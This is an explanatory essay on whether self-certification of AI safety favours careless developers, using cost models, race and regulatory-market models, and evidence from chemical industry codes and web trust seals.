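# Does Self-Certification Favour Careless AI Firms? Compliance Costs and the Survival of Developers

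## What self-certification is and how it could favour careless firms

Under self-certification, a firm does its own checks and declares that it meets a standard. Chemical makers, aircraft builders and, more recently, developers of advanced AI have worked under some version of it. It is cheap and quick, and it leaves technical judgement to people who know the product. The worry is that a firm which takes safety lightly can gain the same standing as a careful rival for much less money, and so may do better in the market.

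Suppose two AI developers sign the same statement, promising to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and publish their findings. One hires a testing team, pays for security and delays a product when the tests go badly. The other has its policy staff write a polished document and releases its product on schedule. A customer comparing the two sees the same promise from both.

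The White House has already tried something close to self-certification. In July 2023 it began collecting eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by the following summer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every signatory. OpenAI reached 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, eleven of the 16 scored zero. The scores do not fully show which companies kept their commitments, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company that scored zero may have neglected security or may have kept its security arrangements private, and the White House had set up no mechanism for finding out which.

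### Who does the checking

Standards bodies avoid the word "self-certification". *First-party attestation* (2018), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, Electropedia, lists it as a term to avoid because readers may think it means a certificate from a certification body. The formal name for the document is a supplier's declaration of conformity, but policy writers still use "self-certification".

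NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes checks by the supplier, the buyer, an independent body and the government. Who picks and pays the checker matters more to whether self-certification favours careless firms. At one extreme, the firm's own declaration is the only check. Responsible Care, a safety and pollution programme that the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, began this way. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how each member assessed itself once a year and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside verification required.

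In the usual form of third-party certification, one step up from self-certification, the firm picks and pays an auditor. The six companies in the White House accord on AI agreed in December 2026 to hire their own auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may end up approving them without real scrutiny, citing financial auditing before the 2008 crisis as an example.

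At the next level, someone other than the firm assigns the auditor. In 1998 the US association of chemical distributors voted to make every member admit inspectors from one outside company, and it ended nine memberships when firms refused, according to Nash in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The arrangement furthest from self-certification is testing by the state. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested AI models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the tests found safety problems which the developers then fixed, though developers take part by choice.

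In practice these positions overlap. The US aviation regulator formally certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the model that crashed in 2018 and 2019, but Boeing employees acting as the regulator's representatives did much of the safety analysis (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*).

Independent checkers may also examine very little. From 1994, a Responsible Care member could ask for outside verification. The verifiers confirmed, for example, that the company had a written plan for chemical transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how thorough an AI audit is. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels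 not yet feasible.

Miller (1985) made a respectable case for letting firms do their own checking in *The FTC and Voluntary Standards*, written while he was chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission. He argued that people in an industry notice problems before officials do, that private rules are easier to scrap when they go out of date, and that the market concerned bears the cost instead of the taxpayer. The first point is especially strong for AI, since the expertise needed to judge the newest systems comes from building them. Barkett and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same fact. They argue that outsiders fall further behind every year, so a developer's claims become harder to test.

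Current AI rules lean mostly towards self-certification. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both build on a safety framework that the developer writes itself. The Code also asks for outside evaluation where a company can find a qualified evaluator. Barkett and colleagues even call self-certification the default way of governing frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of the day.

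### Two kinds of cost, and when lying is cheaper

Compliance cost has two parts. The declaration cost is what a firm spends on lawyers, consultants, fees and staff time to produce the paperwork and obtain the certificate. The safety cost is the cost of actually being safe, which comes from tests, safety staff, delayed releases and leaving out capabilities that are too dangerous. Careful and careless firms pay about the same declaration cost because they submit the same document, though it may burden small firms more than large ones. Only careful firms pay the full safety cost.

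Write D for the declaration cost, S for the safety cost, p for the chance that somebody exposes a false declaration, and F for the penalty that follows. Honest compliance costs D + S. A false declaration costs, on average, D + pF. Since D appears on both sides it drops out, and lying is the cheaper course whenever

pF < S.

A self-certification regime is lenient if the expected penalty for a false declaration is less than the cost of complying. Suppose a proper testing and security programme costs $100 million and the authorities catch one false declaration in twenty. The penalty must then exceed $2 billion for complying to cost less than lying.

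F includes lost customers and lawsuits as well as fines. S is a net figure, because safety spending brings some money back by preventing costly failures and perhaps by winning contracts with governments and regulated industries that want evidence of safety before they buy. How much it brings back is seriously disputed. Many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a firm earns little by preventing damage it would never have had to pay for.

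So self-certification is not necessarily more lenient than a compulsory audit, which is itself lenient if the auditors never fail anybody. Even a scheme that relies only on firms' own declarations can be strict if spot checks are frequent and the penalties ruinous.

The inequality also makes the careless firm look like a calculating one, which it may not be. Barkett and colleagues study the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX, and describe a slower process, the normalisation of deviance: people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the normal way of working. A firm in that condition signs its declaration in good faith. Raising F may do little to it, since it does not believe that it has anything to hide. Its costs are lower than a careful rival's all the same. (All three cases ended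 in disaster, and the authors chose them for their unusually full records, so they show how such drift works and not how often it happens.)

### Why outsiders rarely see a safety culture

Safety culture is how far a firm's people put safety ahead of speed and profit when nobody outside is looking. It is hard to observe because an inspector who arrives by appointment sees how people behave when they are being watched.

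Even inside a firm, division of labour and layers of reporting can keep warnings from the people who could act on them, without anyone intending to conceal anything. Barkett and colleagues call this structural secrecy. At an AI company, safety researchers may know that a test went badly while the people deciding on the release hear only a summary. Outsiders know even less. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture, and found that evaluators usually work under private contracts that limit what they may publish.

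That leaves documents, which are a poor guide to what a company does. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, but acknowledged that a company with strong safety habits and little paperwork would score low, while one that made good promises but followed through poorly would score high. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. Most failures to follow a framework would be less visible than a missing document.

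Without a shared standard, firms respond to public pressure in different ways, and observers can learn something about the firms from those differences. King and Lenox argue that a common code can hide them, because every member points to the same principles in the same words. A firm that has an accident can also cite its membership as proof that it took ordinary care.

### Three effects that look alike

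Suppose there are ten developers, five careful and five careless. Some time after a certificate becomes available, a researcher finds that five firms are certified and four of those are careless. At least three different sequences of events could lead to this result.

In one, the scheme is voluntary, and four careless firms and one careful firm sign up while the others see no need. This is selection into the scheme, or adverse selection in the strict sense, because careless firms seek the certificate more often than careful ones. A chemical company with a bad pollution record that joins Responsible Care to look like its cleaner neighbours would be an example. Careful firms can also have the stronger reason to join. King and Lenox point out that a giant such as Du Pont depends so heavily on the whole industry's reputation that it gains from joining even if other members benefit without doing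 their share. To show which kind of firm joins, a researcher needs to measure how careful firms were before anyone joined, including both those that later signed up and those that stayed out.

In another scenario, all ten firms sign, and then four careful firms and one careless firm close. This is selection by survival, in which careful firms shrink or leave the market because careless rivals have lower costs. For example, an AI developer might spend six months on safety tests and lose its customers to a rival that skipped them. Showing that this happens requires records of entry, exit and market share over a long period, a measure of care for both the firms that disappeared and those that remain, and a way to rule out the ordinary reasons firms fail.

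In the last history, four careful firms and one careless firm sign, and three of the careful ones then let their safety teams run down because the certificate already reassures their customers. This is moral hazard, in which a firm takes less care once it holds the certificate, even though the list of certified firms stays the same. To detect it, a researcher has to follow the same firms from before certification to after it, alongside similar firms that never joined.

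Writers on AI policy often treat these as the same thing. Brundage and colleagues say that markets for frontier AI are prone to adverse selection because responsible developers bear higher safety costs while others make similar claims for less. The term recalls the economist George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons", but the mechanism they describe is a cost disadvantage, which on its own leads to selection by survival. The difference matters because screening applicants helps against selection into the scheme but does nothing for a careful firm that is losing money to a certified rival. Where the law obliges every large developer to publish a framework, developers can't choose whether to join, so selection into the scheme largely disappears and only selection by survival and moral hazard remain.

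King and Lenox describe three ways a certification scheme without penalties might still improve its members: laggards feel shame in front of their peers, managers adopt new norms, and firms copy methods that turn out to save money. Any of these would appear in the data as the opposite of moral hazard, with firms behaving better after they join.

### What each kind of evidence can identify

The evidence is hard to interpret mainly because differences in who joins can look like effects of joining. Suppose certified chemical plants cut their pollution more slowly than uncertified ones. Certification may have made the firms lazy, or the firms that joined may have been those that found cutting pollution hardest. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nobody can know in advance which way this self-selection biases a simple comparison.

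They get round this problem by using the fact that a firm joins Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar non-members gives a better estimate of the effect of membership itself. The method needs a lot of data (they had 2,735 plants over the years 1988 to 2001) and assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

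Pollution is also only a proxy for care. Researchers do not observe safety culture directly, so each study relies on something countable, such as toxic releases, exhaust gases or failed inspections, and can mislead where that measure does not reflect the culture. Showing selection by survival also requires evidence that false declarations are common, that they go unpunished, that they save serious money, and that the firms which then leave are the careful ones. Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this argument.

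| Kind of evidence | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic models | The conditions under which each effect should appear | How large the effect is in any real industry |
| Comparisons of certified and uncertified firms | Selection into the scheme, given data from before firms joined; moral hazard, given data over several years and a correction for self-selection | Selection by survival, if the sample omits firms that closed |
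| Measurements set against declarations | How far declared results depart from real ones | Whether the firm was careless before it declared or became so later |
| Inspection and fraud records | The kinds of false declaration that inspectors catch, and a minimum for their number | The ones nobody caught; a rise in cases may only mean more inspections |
| Experiments on auditors | Whether choosing and paying the auditor changes the verdict, and so the size of p | Which firms join and which survive |
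| Studies of market exit | Which firms leave when compliance costs rise | Whether the leavers were the careful ones, unless somebody measured care as well as size |

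## Economic models: when does the careless firm come out ahead?

Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars shows how a market can break down when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose used cars range in quality from 0 to 2, with every quality equally common. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. Buyers would lose at every other price too, so no cars are sold.

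Akerlof also applied the argument to dishonesty. A trader who passes off bad goods as good cheats customers and also drives honest traders out of business, because customers who can't tell the traders apart pay them all the same low price. An AI developer that only pretends to test its models could push out a careful one in the same way.

Partial information may not help much. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people choose among AI tools in a simulated lemons market. Some lemons are worse than the good tools in two respects, and others in only one. If a label reports only the respect in which a lemon matches the good tools, the lemon looks as good as they do.

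A certificate is one remedy, provided that bad sellers can't get it as easily as good ones. Michael Spence worked out the condition in 1973, using schooling as his example. Able workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, and a year of it costs an able person 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to applicants with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everybody else, an able person spends 0.75 to earn 1 more and goes to school. The others would have to spend 1.5 to earn 1 more, so they stay away, and employers can identify able workers by their diplomas. If schooling cost everyone the same, employers couldn't use it to identify able workers.

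A safety declaration costs careful and careless developers about the same, so on its own it fails Spence's condition that a signal must cost careful developers less. Whether it distinguishes the two groups depends on what happens to developers that lied.

### What a certificate earns each firm

A small model needs only one number besides the declaration cost D, the safety cost S, the chance p that somebody exposes a false declaration and the penalty F. That number is V, the value of the certificate to the firm that holds it, which may consist of extra sales or of permission to sell at all. A careful firm earns

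V − D − S

and a careless one, on average,

V − D − pF.

Let V be 100, D 5, S 30 and F 200, in millions of dollars a year, and suppose the authorities catch one false declaration in twenty (p = 0.05). The careful firm earns 65. The careless firm earns 85 on average, after expected penalties of 10. The two earn the same when pF equals S, which here means the authorities catch 15% of false declarations.

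The careless firm earns more here, but both firms are profitable, so the careful one is in no danger. But if new firms enter and cut their prices until the certificate is worth only 30, the careful firm loses 5 a year and leaves the market, while the careless one still makes 15. Stricter enforcement puts the careful firm ahead. If V is 40 and one in five false declarations is exposed, the careful firm makes 5 and the careless one loses 5.

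| Case | V | D | S | p | F | Careful firm | Careless firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 30 | 0.05 | 200 | 65 | 85 |
| Break-even | 100 | 5 | 30 | 0.15 | 200 | 65 | 65 |
| Fierce competition | 30 | 5 | 30 | 0.05 | 200 | −5 | 15 |
| Milder competition | 40 | 5 | 30 | 0.05 | 200 | 5 | 25 |
| Milder competition, dearer paperwork | 40 | 15 | 30 | 0.05 | 200 | −5 | 15 |
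| Milder competition, stricter enforcement | 40 | 5 | 30 | 0.20 | 200 | 5 | −5 |

The careful firm survives as long as V is at least D + S, and the careless firm as long as V is at least D + pF. At the starting values of D, S, p and F these limits are 35 and 15, so only careless firms survive when V lies between the two. When p rises to 0.2, the careless firm's limit rises to 45, and only careful firms survive between 35 and 45. If anyone can enter the market, competition drives V down towards the lower limit. Enforcement therefore determines which type has the advantage, but the other type survives unless competition pushes V below its limit. Frontier AI has few entrants and may have a high V, in which case careful developers would survive but have less money than careless ones to spend on chips and staff.

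Raising D reduces both firms' earnings by the same amount. In the table, an increase from 5 to 15 drives out the careful firm and leaves the careless one with a profit. Raising D is still tempting for a regulator because longer forms and more documents look strict.

A careful firm that loses money on its certificate may not have to leave the market. If the scheme is voluntary, it can drop the certificate and go on selling without it. And if it would have tested its products anyway, S isn't a cost of joining at all. At the starting values, joining brings that firm V − D, or 95, against 85 for a careless firm. The careful firm then has the stronger reason to join even though it earns less overall. For careless firms to be the keener applicants, the certificate has to be worth more to them, perhaps because customers already trust the careful firms without it. (Benjamin Edelman used Bayes' rule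 to test whether this had happened with trust seals on websites.)

V also depends on what customers believe. Suppose they would pay 100 for a certificate they could trust and nothing for an empty one. If three certified firms in ten are careful and customers know it, V is 30. The careful firms lose 5 each and give up, every remaining certificate is empty, and V drops to zero, where the careless firms lose money too. Careless firms that rely on customers' trust can therefore stay ahead only while customers overrate the certificate. Careless firms are safer where the law lets only certified firms sell, because V then includes the whole profit from being in the market, which they keep even if nobody believes the certificate.

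### Firms that change their ways

These examples assume that a firm is always careful or always careless, but real firms can change. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer argued that competition often spreads widely condemned conduct because it is cheaper. For example, an importer who bribes customs officials pays less duty and can undercut rivals, who must then bribe officials too or lose business. Shleifer made similar arguments about child labour, executive pay, earnings manipulation and the commercial activities of universities.

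Shleifer treats ethical conduct partly as something owners buy. Owners with comfortable profits can afford to act ethically, but competition takes those profits away. In the small model, a careful firm that is losing 5 a year can stop testing and make 15. No firm then closes, so a researcher who looked only at closures would miss the change.

He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for decent conduct and to pass laws that require it. This gives some reassurance about child labour, which a country can correct a generation later, but much less about AI, whose worst accidents might be irreversible.

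### When care pays for itself

S is a net figure, so it can be small. Suppose testing prevents accidents that would have cost the developer 22 a year. S then drops from 30 to 8, which is less than the 10 a careless firm expects to pay in penalties. At the starting values, the careful firm now earns 87 while the careless one still earns 85, although the authorities are no stricter.

Reputation can work the same way if customers notice the difference. *Trust or Check?* (2026) presents an evolutionary model in which users repeatedly decide whether to rely on AI systems and whether to monitor them. The cost of monitoring largely determines whether developers act safely. When that cost is low, unsafe developers lose their users, but when it is high, developers can shift more and more risk onto users.

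Customers may also notice a safety feature and not care. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that Ford promoted safety in 1956 and offered seat belts for an extra $9, but the campaign gave it no competitive edge. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars. Anyone could see whether a car had seat belts, so a better label would not have helped. However, one campaign by one company is thin evidence, and Arbel thinks Volvo was not short-sighted to let other manufacturers use its three-point belt in 1959.

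Some safety work also improves the product. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Careless developers now do it as well. A firm with no interest in safety will still copy any measure that raises its profits, so it differs from a careful rival mostly in skipping the safety work that is unprofitable. The careful firm comes out ahead when its rival miscalculates, for instance because years without an accident have persuaded the rival's managers that the risk is small. This can easily happen, but it can take a long time to affect either firm's profits.

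### Races in which safety costs time

For an AI developer, much of the burden of safety is delay. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two developers for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. At every step, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but runs a risk r of a disaster in which it loses everything. Developers that finish together share the prize.

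In their main calculations the prize is worth 100 for each step of the race, and a step's safety measures cost 1. The expense of safety therefore hardly matters and speed decides nearly everything. Leaving out the small sums and counting the prize per step as 1, the payoffs are:

- two safe developers earn 1/2 each;
- two unsafe developers earn s(1 − r)/2 each, since they finish sooner but may have a disaster;
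- when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer earns nothing and the unsafe one earns s(1 − r).

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when r is greater than 1 − 1/s, but that isn't enough for safe play to prevail. Each of the model's 100 developers occasionally compares its earnings with another's, and the better the other has done, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Safe play therefore prevails only if its combined earnings against a safe and an unsafe opponent exceed those of unsafe play, which requires r to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

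If skipping safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster lies between them, all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but imitation makes them all unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Their lower threshold is so high partly because they count only the developers' own losses. If they also counted harm to outsiders, safety would be better for society at much lower risks, and the zone would be wider.

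The result doesn't depend on whether developers copy each other. The same equations would describe a market in which unsuccessful firms close and new firms imitate the successful ones, so the model can't distinguish selection by survival from the change in conduct that Shleifer described.

Han and colleagues then let developers make promises. Before a race, two developers may each promise to play safe, and either may refuse. If both promise and one cheats, the other can punish it by slowing it down, at some cost to its own speed. A developer that refused to promise can take risks without punishment, but those willing to promise will play unsafe against it too, so refusing brings no lead. The outcome depends on how dangerous the technology is:

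- At low risk, most developers refuse to promise and openly take risks, which is best for the group in this model.
- At middling risk, the most successful developers are those that promise, keep their word and punish cheats.
- At high risk, developers play safe without needing a promise.

Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had promised anything, did worse because it discouraged risk-taking even where the risks were low and worth taking. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

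One of the strategies is to promise safety and then cheat, as a firm does when it signs a false safety declaration. These cheats disappeared when punishers could slow them a lot while losing little speed themselves, but some remained when punishers had to give up as much speed as they took away. Han and colleagues also assume that a developer always sees when its partner has broken the promise, which sets p at 1. The White House commitments of 2023 had no mechanism for detecting breaches and no penalties, so the finding that cheats disappear doesn't carry over to them.

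AI companies may keep racing even if they all comply honestly. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories to safety controls and audits, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models. In Gan's model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Devoting more improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. Each lab counts only the loss to itself.

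Gan takes many of the starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if labs race at full speed. Racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common rule on research spending would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If the labs keep racing but each must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance falls only to 53.6%. These figures are illustrations and are sensitive to the assumptions. For example, Gan can't reproduce the assumed racing speed if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months.

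A single cautious lab accomplishes little in this model. Its rivals slow down only partly, and it gives up some of its chance at the prize. Audits that verify a lab's safety work therefore don't reduce its largest burden, the time it loses. However, Gan's three labs are identical, so the model describes how fast an industry moves and can't show careless labs displacing careful ones.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which racing isn't inevitable. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is only a little ahead of safety knowledge, and both race if it is far ahead. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour the slower pace. Gan notes that the slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, which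 is a particular problem where each firm reports on itself.

### Paying private regulators

A government that lacks the expertise to check AI companies could license private regulators to do it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that the government set the results companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate. The private regulators would compete to develop ways of achieving and checking those results, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them.

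This differs from self-certification because the government sets the goal, and from ordinary third-party certification because the government also supervises the checkers. Later proposals for independent verification bodies follow a similar plan. Clark and Hadfield expect competition to attract money and talent that public agencies can't match. They acknowledge that private regulators could collude with the companies they oversee, and cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. They are more encouraged by private certifiers of medical devices and by Britain's approved regulators of legal services.

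*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) tests the idea by adding private regulators to the race model. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff, which costs 1 per company. Regulators that invest catch 60% of unsafe companies and make them slow down, while the rest catch none. AI companies can see whether their regulator has invested, and some play safe only if it has.

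In the model, paying regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch does not work. Companies behave whenever a good regulator is watching, so a regulator that invests spends 1 and earns nothing, while one that doesn't invest spends nothing. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 per company, a good regulator whose companies behave earns 0.2 after costs, while a poor regulator whose companies misbehave loses the payment and earns nothing. Good regulators therefore tend to spread. The payment has to be larger than the cost of investing in good regulation, or no regulator invests.

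The improvement is partial because, when companies are unsafe no matter who is watching, even a good regulator misses some of them and loses part of its payments. At 1.2, the regulator would be better off not investing, so a market that starts with reckless companies is slow to recover. Regulators that catch too many companies also do harm, by discouraging risk-taking where the risks are low. With these settings, catching about 60% came closest to what was best for the companies as a group.

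Two assumptions make the scheme look better than it is. The model assumes the government can find unsafe companies that the regulators missed, since otherwise the threat to take back the money is empty. That requires a public agency with much of the expertise that private regulators were hired to supply. Bova and colleagues say governments would have to maintain this capacity. The model also matches each company with a regulator, whereas Clark and Hadfield want regulators to compete for customers, which would let a careless company look for a regulator that catches nobody.

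### Rules that fall on one firm in a chain

Most AI products pass through more than one company. A general-purpose developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical notes or customer service. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask what happens when a safety rule covers only one of these companies.

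The simplest version of their model concerns safety alone. The developer brings the product up to some level of safety, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist then adds more, at a cost equal to the square of the addition. Every unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies share. If they share it equally, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

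Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist will still make a small profit by doing all the work itself. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's drops to about 0.005. The finished product's safety level is 0.49, slightly lower than without the rule.

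A lower floor can do more damage. Laufer and colleagues' formulas imply that with a floor of 0.38 the developer still gains by stopping, and safety falls to 0.38. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because by stopping the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. They prove that for every split of the revenue in which both companies get a share, some floor lowers safety.

Regulating both companies can help everyone. If the law requires the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, each company earns 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as without regulation. Both companies already preferred this outcome, but neither could trust the other to pay for its part. The law makes their commitments credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

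A "weak" rule here is one that requires no more safety than companies would have provided anyway, as Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for breaking the rule, whereas under a lenient regime a rule may ask a great deal but firms can ignore it with little penalty. The backfiring result therefore shows that even a rule everybody obeys can reduce safety.

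The set of companies in this model is also fixed. One developer deals with one specialist (or a few, in a larger version), and no rival can replace either. The model therefore shows how much effort each company makes but not which companies survive. A real specialist whose profit fell from 0.1875 to 0.005 might leave the business, but Laufer and colleagues don't model what would happen next.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring. In its economic model, several competing specialists buy access to one developer's AI model and bear the cost of any accidents. Accidents become rarer as the companies gather more safety training data. Because an accident-prone product is more expensive to run, competition pushes specialists to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, since the specialists keep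 part of the benefit. A minimum safety level for either the developer or the specialists makes the product safer, but a strict one may drive the developer out of the market.

The disagreement comes partly from the form of the costs and from how Tsoy models competition and bargaining. Tsoy also considers only smaller failures, such as a chatbot giving a travel agency's customers bad legal advice. It's reasonable to assume that the responsible company pays for failures like these, but not for a catastrophe. Tsoy also gives all the specialists identical costs, so the model can't show whether competition favours careless specialists over careful ones.

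### Making firms reveal what they are

In the model by Bova and colleagues, private regulators have to catch careless companies, and they miss some. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look instead for rules under which every company that meets a requirement chooses to enter the market and every other company chooses to stay out.

In this model, a company pays a fee and picks a licence, which caps the price of its service according to how the service performs in tests. Suppose the fee is 10, and a licence lets the company earn 20 if it passes and nothing if it fails. A company with an 80% chance of passing expects to earn 16 before the fee, so it enters. One with a 30% chance expects 6, so it stays out. Both face the same fee, but the licence is worth less to the unsafe company, so the decision to buy one separates safe companies from unsafe ones, much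 as schooling separates more productive workers from less productive ones in Spence's model.

Singh and colleagues prove that this can work perfectly only if any random mixture of unacceptable systems is itself unacceptable (there is also a technical condition). Suppose the law requires a system to treat men and women equally well. A company might own one model that is bad for men and another that is bad for women. By sending each customer to one of them at random, it could pass the test without improving either model. This problem is likely when a regulator uses a checklist, even if each item could be enforced on its own. The regulator can close the loophole by also banning the mixtures, but this shuts out some companies that deserve to be let in.

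The modelled companies don't compete with one another, and the regulator tests the service itself. A company's own declaration wouldn't work, because a careless company could report whatever results it liked.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the economist Roland Fryer applies the same reasoning to AI policy. He argues that regulators can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that companies take advantage of this. Uniform rules make the problem worse by burdening everyone. Fryer reports working with companies that dropped their hiring algorithms because the legal risk wasn't worth it, even though the algorithms had chosen people more on merit than human judgement did. In the small model, a uniform burden raises D, and raising D doesn't separate careful firms from careless ones.

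Fryer's alternative lets each company choose between two tracks. On the first, it gets lighter rules in return for opening itself completely to a certified auditor. On the second, it keeps its secrets but is strictly liable for harm, so it pays whether or not it was at fault, and the penalties match the full cost to society. A careful company loses little by letting an auditor in, while a careless one would be found out and so should prefer liability. The regulator can therefore infer from a company's choice whether it is careful.

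In an invented example, a careful company causes expected harm of 8 a year and a careless one 40, and safety measures cost 30. The audit track costs 3, and a careless company on it has a 50% chance of being caught and fined 200. The careful company chooses the audit track, where it pays 3 instead of the 8 it would pay under liability. The careless company chooses liability, where it expects to pay 40 instead of 103. With safety measures included, the careful company pays 33 in total, so the careless company would save 7 by becoming careful.

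The menu assumes that companies know whether they are careful or careless. A start-up may not understand its own systems yet, and a company that has slid into bad habits may believe it is safe and pick the audit track. The second case would turn out reasonably well if the auditor is competent, because the company would discover its mistake, but much depends on who appoints the auditor.

Very large accidents are a harder problem because bankruptcy limits what a company can pay. Suppose the careless company's expected harm of 40 comes from a 0.4% chance of a disaster costing 10,000 (in millions of dollars), and the careful company's 8 comes from a 0.08% chance of the same disaster. If neither company could pay more than 1,000 before going bankrupt, liability would cost the careless company only 4 and the careful one 0.8. Both would then choose liability, and the regulator couldn't tell from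 their choices which one was careful. With the safety cost included, the careful company would pay 30.8 and its rival 4, a gap of nearly 27, compared with 20 under the lenient regime in the first line of the table. A legislature could require companies to carry insurance for the full amount, as long as insurers were willing to sell it and could tell which companies were careful.

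## Comparisons of certified and uncertified firms

Economic models can describe when careless firms should want a certificate more than careful ones do. To test whether they have wanted it more in practice, researchers need a measure of conduct that doesn't come from the certificate, since the certificate makes every firm that holds it look careful. They have found such measures for websites that display privacy seals and for American chemical plants, which must report their toxic releases to the government.

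### A test for web seals

From the late 1990s, many websites paid a private body for a seal to display on their sign-up and checkout pages. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which a group of companies founded in 1997 in the hope of avoiding privacy regulation. A site described its own practices, agreed to respond to complaints and paid up to $7,999 a year. This was formally third-party certification, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

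Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, worked out what a sensible visitor should conclude from a seal. Write t for "the site is trustworthy" and s for "the site has a seal". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a site with a seal is trustworthy:

P(t|s) = P(s|t)P(t) / [P(s|t)P(t) + P(s|not t)P(not t)]

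The seal is good news if this is higher than P(t), the chance before the visitor noticed the seal. Dividing both sides by P(t) and rearranging gives

P(s|t) > P(s|t)P(t) + P(s|not t)P(not t).

The right-hand side is an average of the trustworthy sites' chance of having a seal and the untrustworthy sites' chance, weighted by how common each kind of site is. P(s|t) can be larger than that average only if

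P(s|t) > P(s|not t).

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sites are trustworthy, and that 10% of these have a seal, compared with 20% of the other 100. Then 90 trustworthy sites and 20 untrustworthy ones have seals, so a visitor who sees a seal should lower their estimate of the probability that the site is trustworthy from 90% to 82%. Edelman shows that comparing the share of trustworthy sites among those with and without seals always leads to the same conclusion and is easier to do.

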